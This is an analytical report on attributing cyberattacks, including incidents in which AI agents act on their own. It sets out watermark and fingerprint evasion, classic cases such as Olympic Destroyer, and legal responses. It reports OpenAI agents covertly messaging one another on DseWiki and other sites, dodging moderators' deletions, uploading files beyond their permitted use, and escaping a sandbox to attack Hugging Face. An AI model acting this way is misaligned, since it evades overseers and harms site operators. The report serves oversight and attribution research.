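
*AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes a model's fingerprint, which comes from the model's own characteristics, from a watermark, which a developer usually adds on purpose. To watermark text, the developer slightly changes how the model chooses words. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model favors one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favored words. In 200 words of unwatermarked text, about 100 should be favored, with a standard deviation of about seven. The chance of finding 140 is less than one in ten million.

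A watermark can be very strong evidence that a particular model wrote a text, but it needs a cooperative developer and a long enough passage. An attacking agent mostly writes commands, file names and passwords, which leave little room for a watermark because changing a word would break the command. Yan and colleagues point out that a website can't require a model's developer to add one. Pasquini and colleagues left watermarks out of their study of attacking agents, so they have no accuracy figure to compare with the ones above. A watermark also doesn't show who launched an attack, since anyone can copy text from a watermarked model and post it elsewhere.

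### Ways to defeat each method

| Method | What it assumes | Retraining the model | Mixing several models | Changing the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers | The agent takes the quiz, and the tester has samples from the model | Can change its preferences | Answers may match no single model | The harness can send the quiz to another model |
| Writing or behavior | The tester has samples from the model | Can change its habits | Blurs the pattern | The harness can have a second model rewrite the text |
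| Asking for a name | The agent visits the decoy and answers truthfully | Can teach it a different name | Identifies only the model that answers | An instruction to lie is usually enough |
| Watermark | The developer added one, and the tester has the key | May weaken one built into the model | Marks only some of the text | A second model can rewrite the text |

Fingerprinting would have been hard in the July intrusion because OpenAI had never released the research model that drove most of the attack, so nobody outside the company had samples to compare. At best, an investigator might have noticed a resemblance to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and may be related to the research model.

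### The agents on DseWiki

In September 2026, outside researchers linked a large group of agents to OpenAI using mostly names, network addresses and timing. The agents were working on timed research questions and had left answers for one another on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers. The wiki is 25 years old and had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) dates the agents' first successful post there to May 24. The earliest trace it reports on any site is an attempt to edit a public test wiki on May 11.

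The wiki's moderators responded without knowing whose agents these were. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that a moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and cleaned them up as spam. Two weeks later the number of posts jumped, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On June 19, one agent noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so it would last longer.

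Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. Deleting spam, like blocking traffic, only requires recognizing it, but the agents could write pages faster than a volunteer could remove them. Temporarily closing the wiki to edits would probably have worked better, and it wouldn't have required knowing the culprit either. People edited the wiki only about twice a year, so closing it would have inconvenienced almost nobody, though the agents might have moved to another site.

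The evidence survived the deletions because DseWiki keeps a history of every edit longer than 64 characters. After the Hugging Face attack, Von Arx and colleagues searched the internet for other agents and rebuilt the deleted pages from this history. They counted about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on DseWiki, and published their findings on September 4.

### How easily someone could have faked the evidence

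| Evidence | What faking it would take | What it shows if genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Names such as "OpenAIResearcher" | Typing a name | Very little by itself |
| Microsoft Azure addresses behind about 98.5% of the edits | Renting servers from Azure | The operator used the same cloud as OpenAI and many others |
| Thousands of posts about the same timed questions | Running many agents for weeks, or imitating them | The agents were working on one set of tasks |
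| Visits from OpenAI's own network | Access to that network, or tampering with the wiki's records | Someone at OpenAI was reading the wiki |
| Edits that stopped a day after the first visit | Stopping on cue, or a coincidence | Someone at OpenAI may have been able to stop the agents |
| OpenAI's acknowledgement | A false confession by OpenAI | The agents were OpenAI's |

The agents used more than 3,700 names, according to *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). About half referred to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The number of names adds little evidence about who developed the agents, because a program can type a false name thousands of times. The decoy experiments also show how often agents misidentify themselves without being told to lie.

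Some agents identify themselves reliably. OpenAI's public ChatGPT agent signs its requests with a private key, and Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the web address where a site can get the matching public keys. An impostor would have to steal the private key to fake the signature. But a missing signature doesn't rule a company out, since it can run other agents that don't sign their requests.

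The best evidence that outsiders found is the visits to the wiki from OpenAI's network in San Francisco. Addresses on that network first appeared in the wiki's records on June 21, and the visitors browsed as a person would. Such visits are hard to fake from outside the network because the wiki sends each page to the address that requested it. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days but stopped on June 22. They returned only once, on July 1 and 2, to work on a different topic. Von Arx and colleagues also found visits from 33 OpenAI-related addresses on June 26, the day before the alert that OpenAI's security staff traced to a different test.

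The timing is weaker evidence than the visits. DseWiki publishes its visitors' addresses, so an impostor could have seen OpenAI arrive and stopped the agents at that moment. This seems very unlikely, because a hoaxer would have had to spend a month posting on a wiki that almost nobody read. More plausibly, the agents may have belonged to one of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's staff might have discovered the misuse, looked at the wiki and closed the customer's account, which would have produced the same visits and the same silence afterward. The main evidence against this was names such as "OAIResearchMar26", which anyone could have typed. Outsiders therefore had good reason to think OpenAI was involved, but much less reason to be sure it was the operator.

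OpenAI first told reporters that it couldn't respond to a report it had not seen, according to SiliconANGLE. It settled the question on September 5, the day after the researchers published, by acknowledging that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. A company has little reason to confess falsely to something so embarrassing. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had considered the episode similar to other examples of misalignment it had already shared. The European Commission also confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

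The acknowledgement doesn't mean the wiki agents attacked Hugging Face. Von Arx and colleagues think the attackers were probably a separate group, partly because they had to escape from a sandbox before they could reach the web, while OpenAI had given the wiki agents permission to read it. Identifying the company still left open which of its agents had done what.

### Volunteers look for more sites

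Within hours of the report, others were finding more traces. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He belongs to Swarmchasers, an online volunteer group that has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, most with only a handful of posts. The volunteers could read the posts but had not linked most of the sites to any company, and many of the finds had not been independently confirmed.

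Other investigators used similar methods. Some matched strings of text or usernames from DseWiki to ones left elsewhere around the same time, some searched for posts about the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa, and a few traced posts to Azure addresses. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) mentions nearly 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher built, and more than 100 messages about the Iowa question on text-sharing sites.

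A long, unusual string that appears on two sites at about the same time is good evidence that the posts are connected. The match is much more convincing if a site's own records show that the post is from before September 4, because anyone could copy the agents' messages once Von Arx and colleagues had published them. A shared topic is weaker evidence, because two unrelated groups of agents could be working on the same public benchmark. Even a perfect match only links a site to DseWiki. The further link to OpenAI depends on OpenAI's admission that the DseWiki agents were its own.

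Satter and Seetharaman report that one researcher counted 18 new sites and Von Arx's group counted 23. All the investigators Reuters spoke to agreed that there were more than ten, but Reuters could not verify every site. OpenAI did not directly answer when Reuters asked how many there were. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis, said on September 9 that OpenAI had not contacted him.

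On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports on its models' behavior. According to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), one report describes agents that were supposed to use only local files but uploaded files to public websites to share them. If OpenAI listed the sites and dates in such cases, volunteers could check their unexplained finds against the list. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI's agents could still have used a site that its reports don't mention. Other developers' agents may also have left some of the posts.

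## Is attribution hard, or mainly slow and political?

DseWiki's moderators spent the summer of 2026 deleting posts without knowing whose agents had written them, though OpenAI's staff had apparently known since June. Some scholars of cyber conflict think victims often can't find out who attacked them. Others think somebody usually can, but may need months and may then keep quiet.

### Anonymity and its limits

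Pessimists about attribution point to the way the internet works. Each packet of data carries its sender's address, but the routers that forward it read only the destination, so a sender can write a false address. Even a true one identifies a connection rather than a person. If attackers can stay anonymous, nobody can deter them by threatening punishment. In 2010 Mike McConnell, a former director of the National Security Agency, proposed re-engineering the internet so that investigators could trace an attack "in milliseconds", with evidence good enough for diplomats, armed forces and courts.

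*Untangling Attribution* (Clark and Landau, 2011) argues that forged internet addresses are not the main difficulty, because most intruders have to use a real one. A forged address works for flooding a website with traffic, but not for stealing files or controlling a machine, because the replies go to the forged address. Within a country whose internet providers cooperate, investigators can often trace a real address to a customer's name, as American record companies did when they sued people for sharing music.

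An attack in several stages is harder to trace, as in Lin's example, where the trail from Tony's computer leads first to Karen's. Investigators need each machine's logs to find the previous machine, and each machine may be in a different country, where officials may be slow or hostile. If investigators have an independent 70% chance of getting usable logs from each of three machines, they have only about a 34% chance (0.7³) of following the whole trail. Clark and Landau mention anecdotal evidence that attackers choose countries where nobody is likely to investigate.

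McConnell's redesign would do little about this. If every packet carried a personal identifier, the packets reaching Tony would identify only Karen. The change would also expose dissidents, police and spies who rely on anonymity.

Jurisdiction can prevent a response even when investigators know the culprit. The Filipino developer of the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread in 2000, faced no charges because the Philippines did not outlaw such acts until three months later.

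Clark and Landau answer McConnell well, but their answer is only partly reassuring because they also say that many sophisticated attacks have several stages. Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, gives a different reason for reassurance by arguing that punishment is only one way to discourage attacks, and that the attribution problem does much less to weaken good defenses, shared interests between countries, or norms against certain kinds of attack.

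### Effort, mistakes and stakes

Rid and Buchanan write that attribution is "what states make of it", meaning that the result depends on how much time, skill and political capital a government invests. Their best example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the US Defense Department, NASA and other organizations that came to light in 1998. Investigators began with computer evidence, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old aerial images of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. Eventually they attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

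Rid and Buchanan also argue that an attacker who wants to stay anonymous has to succeed every time, which reverses the common saying that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to turn on the software that hid his IP address before logging in to a chat system the FBI was watching, and was later arrested.

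They accept that a skilled opponent, a shortage of experts or a tight deadline will make the result worse. But their evidence may also make attribution look easier than it is. They worked largely from published reports, in which they say the most convincing proof usually came from an attacker's mistake. Attackers who made no mistakes would rarely appear in such reports.

Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution gets easier as the stakes rise. A large attack takes more preparation and more people, so the attackers have more chances to make mistakes, and the victim has more reason to pay for a long investigation. Anonymity would then mostly protect people who carry out minor attacks. Stuxnet fits this argument because its creators needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and probably some centrifuges to practice on, which ruled out almost everyone except a few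 governments.

### Naming as a separate decision

A government that knows who attacked it can say so publicly, tell the attacker privately, or keep the knowledge to itself and its allies. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, treat this decision as separate from identifying the attacker. They say it depends on the quality of the intelligence, the severity of the attack, relations with other countries and what the government plans to do next. They conclude that "more public attribution is not always better".

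Whether publicly naming an attacker helps depends on the purpose. A Columbia University study of nine hacking groups found that exposing them had failed to deter them but had made them pause, presumably to replace tools and servers. Naming can also help defenders. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the NSA, said the agency had publicly linked one software flaw to Russian military intelligence because administrators patch faster when they hear that a foreign spy service is using a flaw. This is some evidence against Robert M. Lee's view that naming countries usually harms day-to-day defense, although proof that criminals were using the flaw might have hurried administrators just as well.

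### How long governments take

The table compares when seven attacks came to light with when the US government formally blamed someone. The middle column gives the earliest sign that an investigator had a culprit in mind. Three of those dates come from Washington Post reports about what intelligence agencies had concluded, so they are less certain than the others.

| Attack | Came to light | Earlier sign of a conclusion | Formal US naming | Delay |
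|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 24, 2014 | None with a clear date | December 19, 2014 (North Korea) | 25 days |
| WannaCry | May 12, 2017 | Mid-June 2017: NSA reportedly has "moderate confidence" | December 18, 2017 (North Korea) | 220 days |
| NotPetya | June 27, 2017 | November 2017: CIA reportedly has "high confidence" | February 15, 2018 (Russia) | 233 days |
| SolarWinds | December 13, 2020 | January 5, 2021: US agencies say "likely Russian" | April 15, 2021 (Russia) | 123 days |
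| Viasat | February 24, 2022 | By March 24, 2022: US officials reportedly blame Russia | May 10, 2022 (Russia) | 75 days |
| Bybit | February 21, 2025 | Same day: an independent researcher blames North Korean hackers | February 26, 2025 (North Korea) | 5 days |
| Binance | Late October 2026 | None with a clear date | November 2026 (North Korea) | Weeks at most |

The delays had different causes. For NotPetya, destructive malware that spread from Ukraine around the world, the CIA seems to have needed more than four months to become highly confident, and the White House took about three more to announce the attribution. For WannaCry, six of the seven months came after the NSA's first reported assessment. Politics may explain some of that time, but the agency may also have used it to move from moderate to high confidence.

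Politics is easier to see in other cases. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya on July 1, 2017, four days after the attack. Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces, so it had little diplomatic reason to wait. The accusation was right, but that doesn't show how much evidence the service had by then. In another case, spies tampered with software from the company SolarWinds to get into government networks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russia within a week of the discovery, but President Trump suggested the next day that it might have been China. The next administration issued the formal statement and announced sanctions at the same time.

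Preparing a joint statement takes time too. Viasat's satellite network lost service as Russia invaded Ukraine. Kuehn (2023) dates the US statement on Viasat to May 10, 2022, the same day the European Union and Britain blamed Russia.

After about $1.5 billion was stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the FBI quickly named North Korea as the culprit because naming it had an immediate use. The FBI's notice listed the addresses holding the stolen money and asked other exchanges to block them. The thieves' transactions were also on a public ledger, so investigators could follow them without a foreign government's permission. The Record reported a similar FBI announcement in November 2026, after hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance.

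Governments did not name attackers faster when the stakes were higher. NotPetya, which the White House called the most destructive cyberattack in history, had the longest delay. This doesn't refute Lindsay, whose argument is about whether investigators can identify an attacker, not how soon a government will name one. The table can't confirm his argument either, because it includes only attacks whose culprit was eventually named.

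### What the datasets count

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) includes many attacks that never became famous. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. According to EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which counts attributions since 2022, the vast majority of recorded incidents are eventually attributed. Most attributions come within four months of the incident's start, but some take 50 months or longer. Attributions made through official statements or legal charges tend to come later than other kinds.

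These figures make attribution look easier than it is, partly because the tracker counts a security company's report, an official's leak and an attacker's own boast as attributions. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) found that 23 of 41 ransomware attacks in the EU in 2025 (56%) were publicly attributed to a criminal group. But these groups mostly name themselves to extort their victims, and the attributions usually don't include a country.

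A group's name can be public for years before anyone identifies its sponsor. NoName057(16), which floods European websites with traffic, appeared in March 2022, and governments at first treated it as a group of pro-Russian volunteers. In December 2025 the United States and its partners said an organization set up on the Kremlin's behalf had created it.

EuRepoC's selection rules also favor attributed incidents. The project's codebook, EuRepoC (2023), lists attack by a state as one of the criteria for inclusion, so an attack that nobody has linked to a state has one fewer way to qualify. The project's founders wrote in Lawfare that they look for incidents that led to a policy response, such as sanctions or an indictment, which usually means someone had already identified a suspect. EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing April 2023* (2024) explains that since March 2023 the project has recorded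 every attack on critical infrastructure, whether or not it has a political connection. This probably added many ordinary crimes, so the shares of attributed incidents before and after that date aren't comparable.

According to the tracker, attribution is getting faster, but this may be partly because slow cases haven't been counted yet. The only 2025 attacks in the average so far are those that investigators attributed quickly. If they solve another in 2029, its four-year delay will enter the average only then.

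EuRepoC's evidence is better on the politics. Rottinger and colleagues found no joint attributions by several countries in 2025 for specific attacks on EU members, but five for attacks elsewhere. Germany formally blamed Russia in 2025 for an August 2024 intrusion at its air traffic control agency, although the media had pointed to Russia shortly after it happened. The EU responded only in May 2025 to an intrusion at the Czech foreign ministry that began in 2022. A shortage of evidence may be part of the reason. SWP (2021), a study from a German foreign policy institute, found that EU attributions take a long time and rely on intelligence from NATO partners.

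### False clues at the Winter Olympics

On February 9, 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware later called Olympic Destroyer began wiping the organizers' computers. It took down the Games' website and Wi-Fi and disrupted ticketing. Within days, security companies had found similarities to tools used by North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers.

The best match was with Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, called a Rich header, in the programs they build. It lists which versions of the tools the programmer used. Kaspersky found that the header in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in an earlier Lazarus program. Few people knew the header existed, so it seemed unlikely that someone had faked it.

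Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the rest of the file. According to the header, the programmer had used tools from the 1990s, but the code contained features of a version of those tools released in 2010. Someone had copied the header from the Lazarus program without changing the rest of the file to match.

Finding the forgery made North Korea a less likely culprit, but the malware still obscured the real one. Michael Matonis of the security company FireEye found a connection through records of earlier attacks, as the journalist Andy Greenberg later reported. Starting from the malicious documents the attackers had sent before the Games, Matonis followed the attackers' servers to a domain name that had also appeared in the 2016 intrusions into American state election systems. US officials had linked those intrusions to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

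US officials had reached the same conclusion much sooner. *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019) cites a Washington Post report in which they blamed Russian spies. The report appeared on February 24, 2018, 15 days after the attack. The Justice Department did not charge GRU officers until October 2020, 32 months after the attack. A criminal case needs named people and evidence that prosecutors can show in court, so some of this delay was legal rather than diplomatic.

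Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016) had already collected examples of false clues in *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks*. Once attackers start planting a clue, it becomes weaker evidence even when it is genuine. Suppose a piece of code appears in 50% of one group's attacks and 1% of everyone else's. Finding it favors that group by 50 to one. If others begin planting it in 25% of their attacks, the ratio falls to two to one.

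*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show how uncertainty about who attacked can encourage attacks. The defender sees an unreliable signal of who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. If one country becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and everyone else less, so the others can attack at lower risk. North Korea's reputation would have made it a useful country for Russia to hide behind in 2018.

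### Who does the naming

Investigators may identify the right culprit and still not be believed. Edwards and colleagues (2017) point out that experts doubted the FBI's conclusion about Sony until the bureau released more evidence. The FBI's director then said that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their North Korean addresses. The New York Times reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. That access would explain the government's confidence, but the government could hardly have offered it as proof at the time.

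Rid and Buchanan therefore want governments to publish more details when they accuse an attacker. Details make the accusation more credible, let outsiders correct mistakes and help other possible victims defend themselves. They contrast a 2012 speech by the US defense secretary with the 2014 indictment of five Chinese officers. The speech only hinted that Iran had attacked a Saudi oil company, while the indictment named the victims and gave dates. But even the indictment contained little forensic evidence, and publishing more can show an attacker what investigators have learned about it.

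Accused countries object to how public attribution works. In a joint volume by American and Chinese scholars, edited by Perkovich and colleagues, Fan Yang discusses the legal problems with "ill-substantiated" public accusations. One proposed remedy is an independent international body that would investigate attacks and publish its findings. Eichensehr (2020) thinks such a body should supplement the governments, companies and researchers that now do this work rather than replace them, because having many investigators makes public attributions more likely to achieve their aims. The Olympic Destroyer case supports this view, since one company exposed the forgery and a researcher at another found the link to Russia.

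Eichensehr's point matters more when the suspect is an AI developer, because the developer may hold most of the evidence against itself. In July, Hugging Face could compare OpenAI's account with its own records, and OpenAI later let METR and Redwood Research examine its transcripts. In the DseWiki case, outsiders had to build the case from public edits before OpenAI would confirm it.

### An AI with no sponsor

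The problem Clark and Landau describe applies directly to AI agents, which can work through a chain of other people's machines as human attackers do. OpenAI found the connection seven days after Hugging Face cut off the intruder. That may be close to a best case, because both companies are American and were willing to talk. An agent working through servers in countries that don't cooperate could be much harder to trace.

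The methods that solved Moonlight Maze apply less well to a rogue AI. If nobody ordered the attack, there is no officer to recruit as an informant, no planning to intercept and no headquarters to photograph. An unreleased model may have no earlier campaigns to compare with the attack, and developers replace their models so often that any record of them soon goes out of date. Matonis, by contrast, could use a clue from 2016 because the GRU was still reusing its infrastructure.

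A developer's logs can more than make up for the lack of human sources, because they can record the attacker's reasoning at every step, which investigators of human spies rarely get to see. But if the attacker is an open-weight model running on hijacked machines, investigators might have neither human sources nor logs.

AI agents partly weaken Lindsay's argument, because a large attack no longer needs a large team of people, any of whom might talk or make a mistake. But the argument also gains support, because hundreds of agents use a lot of computing power, which somebody has to buy or steal, and they can leave an enormous trail, as they did at Hugging Face. Agents could also make false clues much easier to produce, since they can read published reports on every known hacking group and consistently copy several of a group's habits, whereas the Olympic forger copied one.

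The greatest danger is blaming a state for something no state did. *Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) proposes narrowing the list of possible sponsors by asking which governments had the motive, means and opportunity to use outside hackers. The method is meant to reduce false accusations, but it assumes that a sponsor may exist. Applied to Hugging Face in early July, it would probably have produced a list of countries that want American AI technology and have skilled hackers, and a safety test gone wrong would not have been on it. Investigators can reduce this risk by considering from the start the possibility that nobody ordered it, and by asking AI developers early whether any of their systems are missing or misbehaving.

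The politics of attribution also differ for a rogue AI. Egloff and Smeets describe a government deciding whether to accuse someone else, but the first to know about a rogue AI may be its developer, which must decide whether to accuse itself. OpenAI did so within about a day of linking its agents to Hugging Face, which already had evidence against the company. With the wiki agents, it took more than two months. A government might also hesitate to blame a leading company in its own country.

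Even a confession doesn't settle how much the attacker is to blame. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* argues that knowing who launched a cyberattack is often not enough to judge how culpable they are, because cyberattacks work indirectly and can serve several purposes. With an AI, investigators may also have to show that no person wanted the attack, and there may be no record that could prove it. They can search the operator's instructions, messages and payments for signs of an order, but a careful operator could have hidden it.

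## Sanctions, prosecution and retaliation: responses aimed at someone

Sanctions, prosecution, lawsuits and retaliation penalize a target in the hope that it will stop, pay for the damage or serve as a warning to others. They fail if the penalty falls on a party that neither caused the harm nor could have prevented it.

### What sanctions, charges and lawsuits require

The United States sanctions foreign hackers mainly under a 1977 law on international emergencies and an executive order from 2015. The Treasury Department gathers evidence, consults the State and Justice departments, and adds a name to a public list. American companies must then freeze any of the target's property they hold and stop doing business with it. The Treasury can list a person or organization only if it concludes that the target took part in, or supported, a serious cyber threat from abroad. It doesn't need the legal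 name of everyone involved. In 2019, for example, it listed the North Korean hacking group Lazarus as an organization. The European Union, which needs the agreement of all its members, can list an individual hacker without formally holding a state responsible.

A criminal case can begin without a suspect. American investigators can search a server if they persuade a judge that it probably holds evidence of a crime, and they don't have to show that its owner committed one. Charges require a defendant, whom prosecutors then have to bring to court by arrest or extradition. They also have to prove every element of the offense, including what the defendant knew or intended. Many foreign hackers who are charged never reach a courtroom, although the charges limit where they can safely travel.

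A victim who wants damages has to name someone, deliver the complaint to them and show that they are legally responsible for the loss. A victim who wins will still collect little if the defendant has no money within the court's reach.

### Seizing property from unknown owners

Property is the main exception, because a court can often act on a domain name or a sum of money before anyone knows who controls it.

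In February 2010 Microsoft sued 27 defendants it couldn't name, listed as "John Does", over a spam botnet called Waledac. A federal court in Virginia ordered VeriSign, the registry for .com, to disable 277 domain names. In cases like this, the plaintiff asks for an emergency order without telling the defendants, and must give specific facts showing that it would suffer immediate and irreparable harm before they could respond. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the court extends it. The plaintiff then tries to notify the defendants, for instance at the email addresses they used to register the domains, and can ask for a default judgment if nobody appears. This works against unknown defendants because the registry is known and obeys court orders.

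Microsoft later used the same method against people who were abusing AI. In December 2024 it sued ten John Does who had used stolen API keys to generate harmful images with OpenAI models hosted on Microsoft's cloud. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme before Microsoft had named any defendants. Members of the group began speculating about who the John Does were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. The seizure helped Microsoft identify four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, whom it had named by the end of February 2025.

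Governments can go further with civil forfeiture, in which they sue the property itself. One example is *United States v. 280 Virtual Currency Accounts*, filed in 2020 over cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers had stolen. The government has to connect the property to a crime and announce the case, so that anyone with a claim, including an innocent owner, can contest it.

To seize money, someone also has to be able to move it. After the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoin in May 2021, the FBI followed the payment to an address whose private key it had obtained, and seized 63.7 bitcoin without having to arrest anyone first. In November 2026 the FBI said the United States had seized $1.2 billion of the cryptocurrency stolen from Binance, according to a headline carried by Netscape. That is about a fifth of the total stolen, and recovering it depended on finding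 the money rather than catching the thieves.

Seizure can therefore work like a sinkhole, by taking away something the attacker is using. Both can also harm bystanders, as happened to No-IP's customers. A rogue AI that pays for its own servers would need money, so investigators who found and seized its cryptocurrency might be able to stop it from renting more computers without knowing who had launched the AI.

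### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is an example of the government trying to sanction software that nobody controls. It is a "mixer" on Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Users deposit cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, with a cryptographic proof that they made a deposit, without revealing which one. The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the ledger that run automatically. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their ability to change or remove the main pools.

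The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying criminals had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million that Lazarus had stolen. The listing included the addresses of the mixer's smart contracts, so Americans could no longer legally use the contracts, even just for privacy. Six users sued, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

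In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the users in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The 1977 law lets the president block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that owning something means being able to keep others from using it. Nobody could do that with the unchangeable contracts, so they were not property.

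The Treasury had argued that the programs were contracts or services, both of which its regulations treat as property. The court answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and that these programs were tools for providing a service rather than the service itself. It said Congress would have to fill any gap in the law. The ruling did not cover smart contracts that somebody could still change. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

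While they lasted, the sanctions led GitHub to take down the project's code and kept many law-abiding users away. But the contracts kept running, and the court pointed out that the North Korean hackers could still use them.

Prosecutors had more success with the people who built Tornado Cash. A Dutch court convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Both men had built and promoted a service, and prosecutors could argue about what they knew. Prosecutors would have a harder case against a developer whose AI escaped despite the developer's efforts to contain it.

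### An AI without an owner

A rogue AI would fit sanctions law even less well than Tornado Cash did. The Treasury can list people and organizations, and an AI acting for nobody is arguably neither. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, the AI's program might not count as property either if copies had spread so widely that nobody could stop others from running them. The ruling interprets one law and binds only courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so courts elsewhere could disagree.

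The comparison is limited because no single owner can edit the ledger that holds the Tornado Cash contracts, whereas every copy of an AI runs on a computer that somebody owns. Even if nobody owns the AI, the computer's owner can delete the copy, and a court can order them to do so, provided that responders can find the computer.

Sanctions would reach the AI's money only if a foreign person or country had an interest in it. Forfeiture doesn't have that requirement, but the government must connect the money to a crime, and most computer crimes require a guilty state of mind. If no human intended the theft, a court might have to decide whether a crime took place. The victims would probably have a simpler claim, because a person can usually recover stolen property without proving the thief's state of mind.

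Congress could close some of these gaps by banning Americans from knowingly renting servers to a listed AI or processing its payments. Such a ban would work by threatening the people and companies the AI depends on, and they would need a way to recognize the AI. A rogue AI could change its accounts and addresses, so the list would soon go out of date.

### Retaliation and the Robot Insurgency exercise

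A government can retaliate mildly, for example by expelling diplomats, without proving anything to a court. International law requires more for countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as disrupting another state's computers. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission drew up in 2001, a state may take countermeasures only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act, so the victim must show that the attackers were officials, or acted on the state's instructions or under its control. The victim should normally demand that the attacks stop before it responds, and must respond proportionately. If it takes countermeasures against the wrong state, it breaks the law itself. A state may use force in self-defense only in response to an armed attack, and few cyberattacks would qualify as one.

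As an exception, the same rules let a state plead necessity when it faces a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, even if no other state has done anything wrong. A state could then disrupt a server abroad to stop an attack by a suspected rogue AI without knowing who was behind it. The plea would not justify punishing anyone, and it would apply only if the state had no other way to protect itself and did not seriously harm another state's essential interests.

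*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that tested how officials might choose a response before they know the culprit. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the US president's senior national security advisers. Current or former government officials filled about a third of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest.

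The exercise opens with a massive cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents with unknown goals, which have spread around the world and started taking over factories.

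The players favored very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | What players favored | What this meant for relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and acting first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Building a broad international coalition | China would ideally join |
| A rogue AI | Locking down networks quickly, before the AI could spread | Rapid, close cooperation |

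The players thought they could not mobilize against China and ask for its help with a shared emergency at the same time. If the real culprit were an AI, retaliating against China would hit an innocent country and lose the United States the partner it most needed.

Players also said that fear of further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action. This is worrying because they would be most afraid at the start, when they knew least about the culprit. A rogue AI could unintentionally create this situation if it attacked several countries at once and each suspected a rival.

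They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "attribution agnostic". These steps, none of which punishes anyone, included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Four short games can't predict what a real government would do, and the designers wrote the scenario partly to explore a loss of control over AI. But the disagreement about China seems likely to recur in a real crisis, because it follows from what each response is for. Many players also thought an AI that had spread as far as the one in the scenario might be nearly impossible to stop, even after they had identified it.

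### Why naming OpenAI did not settle who was liable

More than four months after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, lawyers were still arguing about what, if anything, the company was liable for.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

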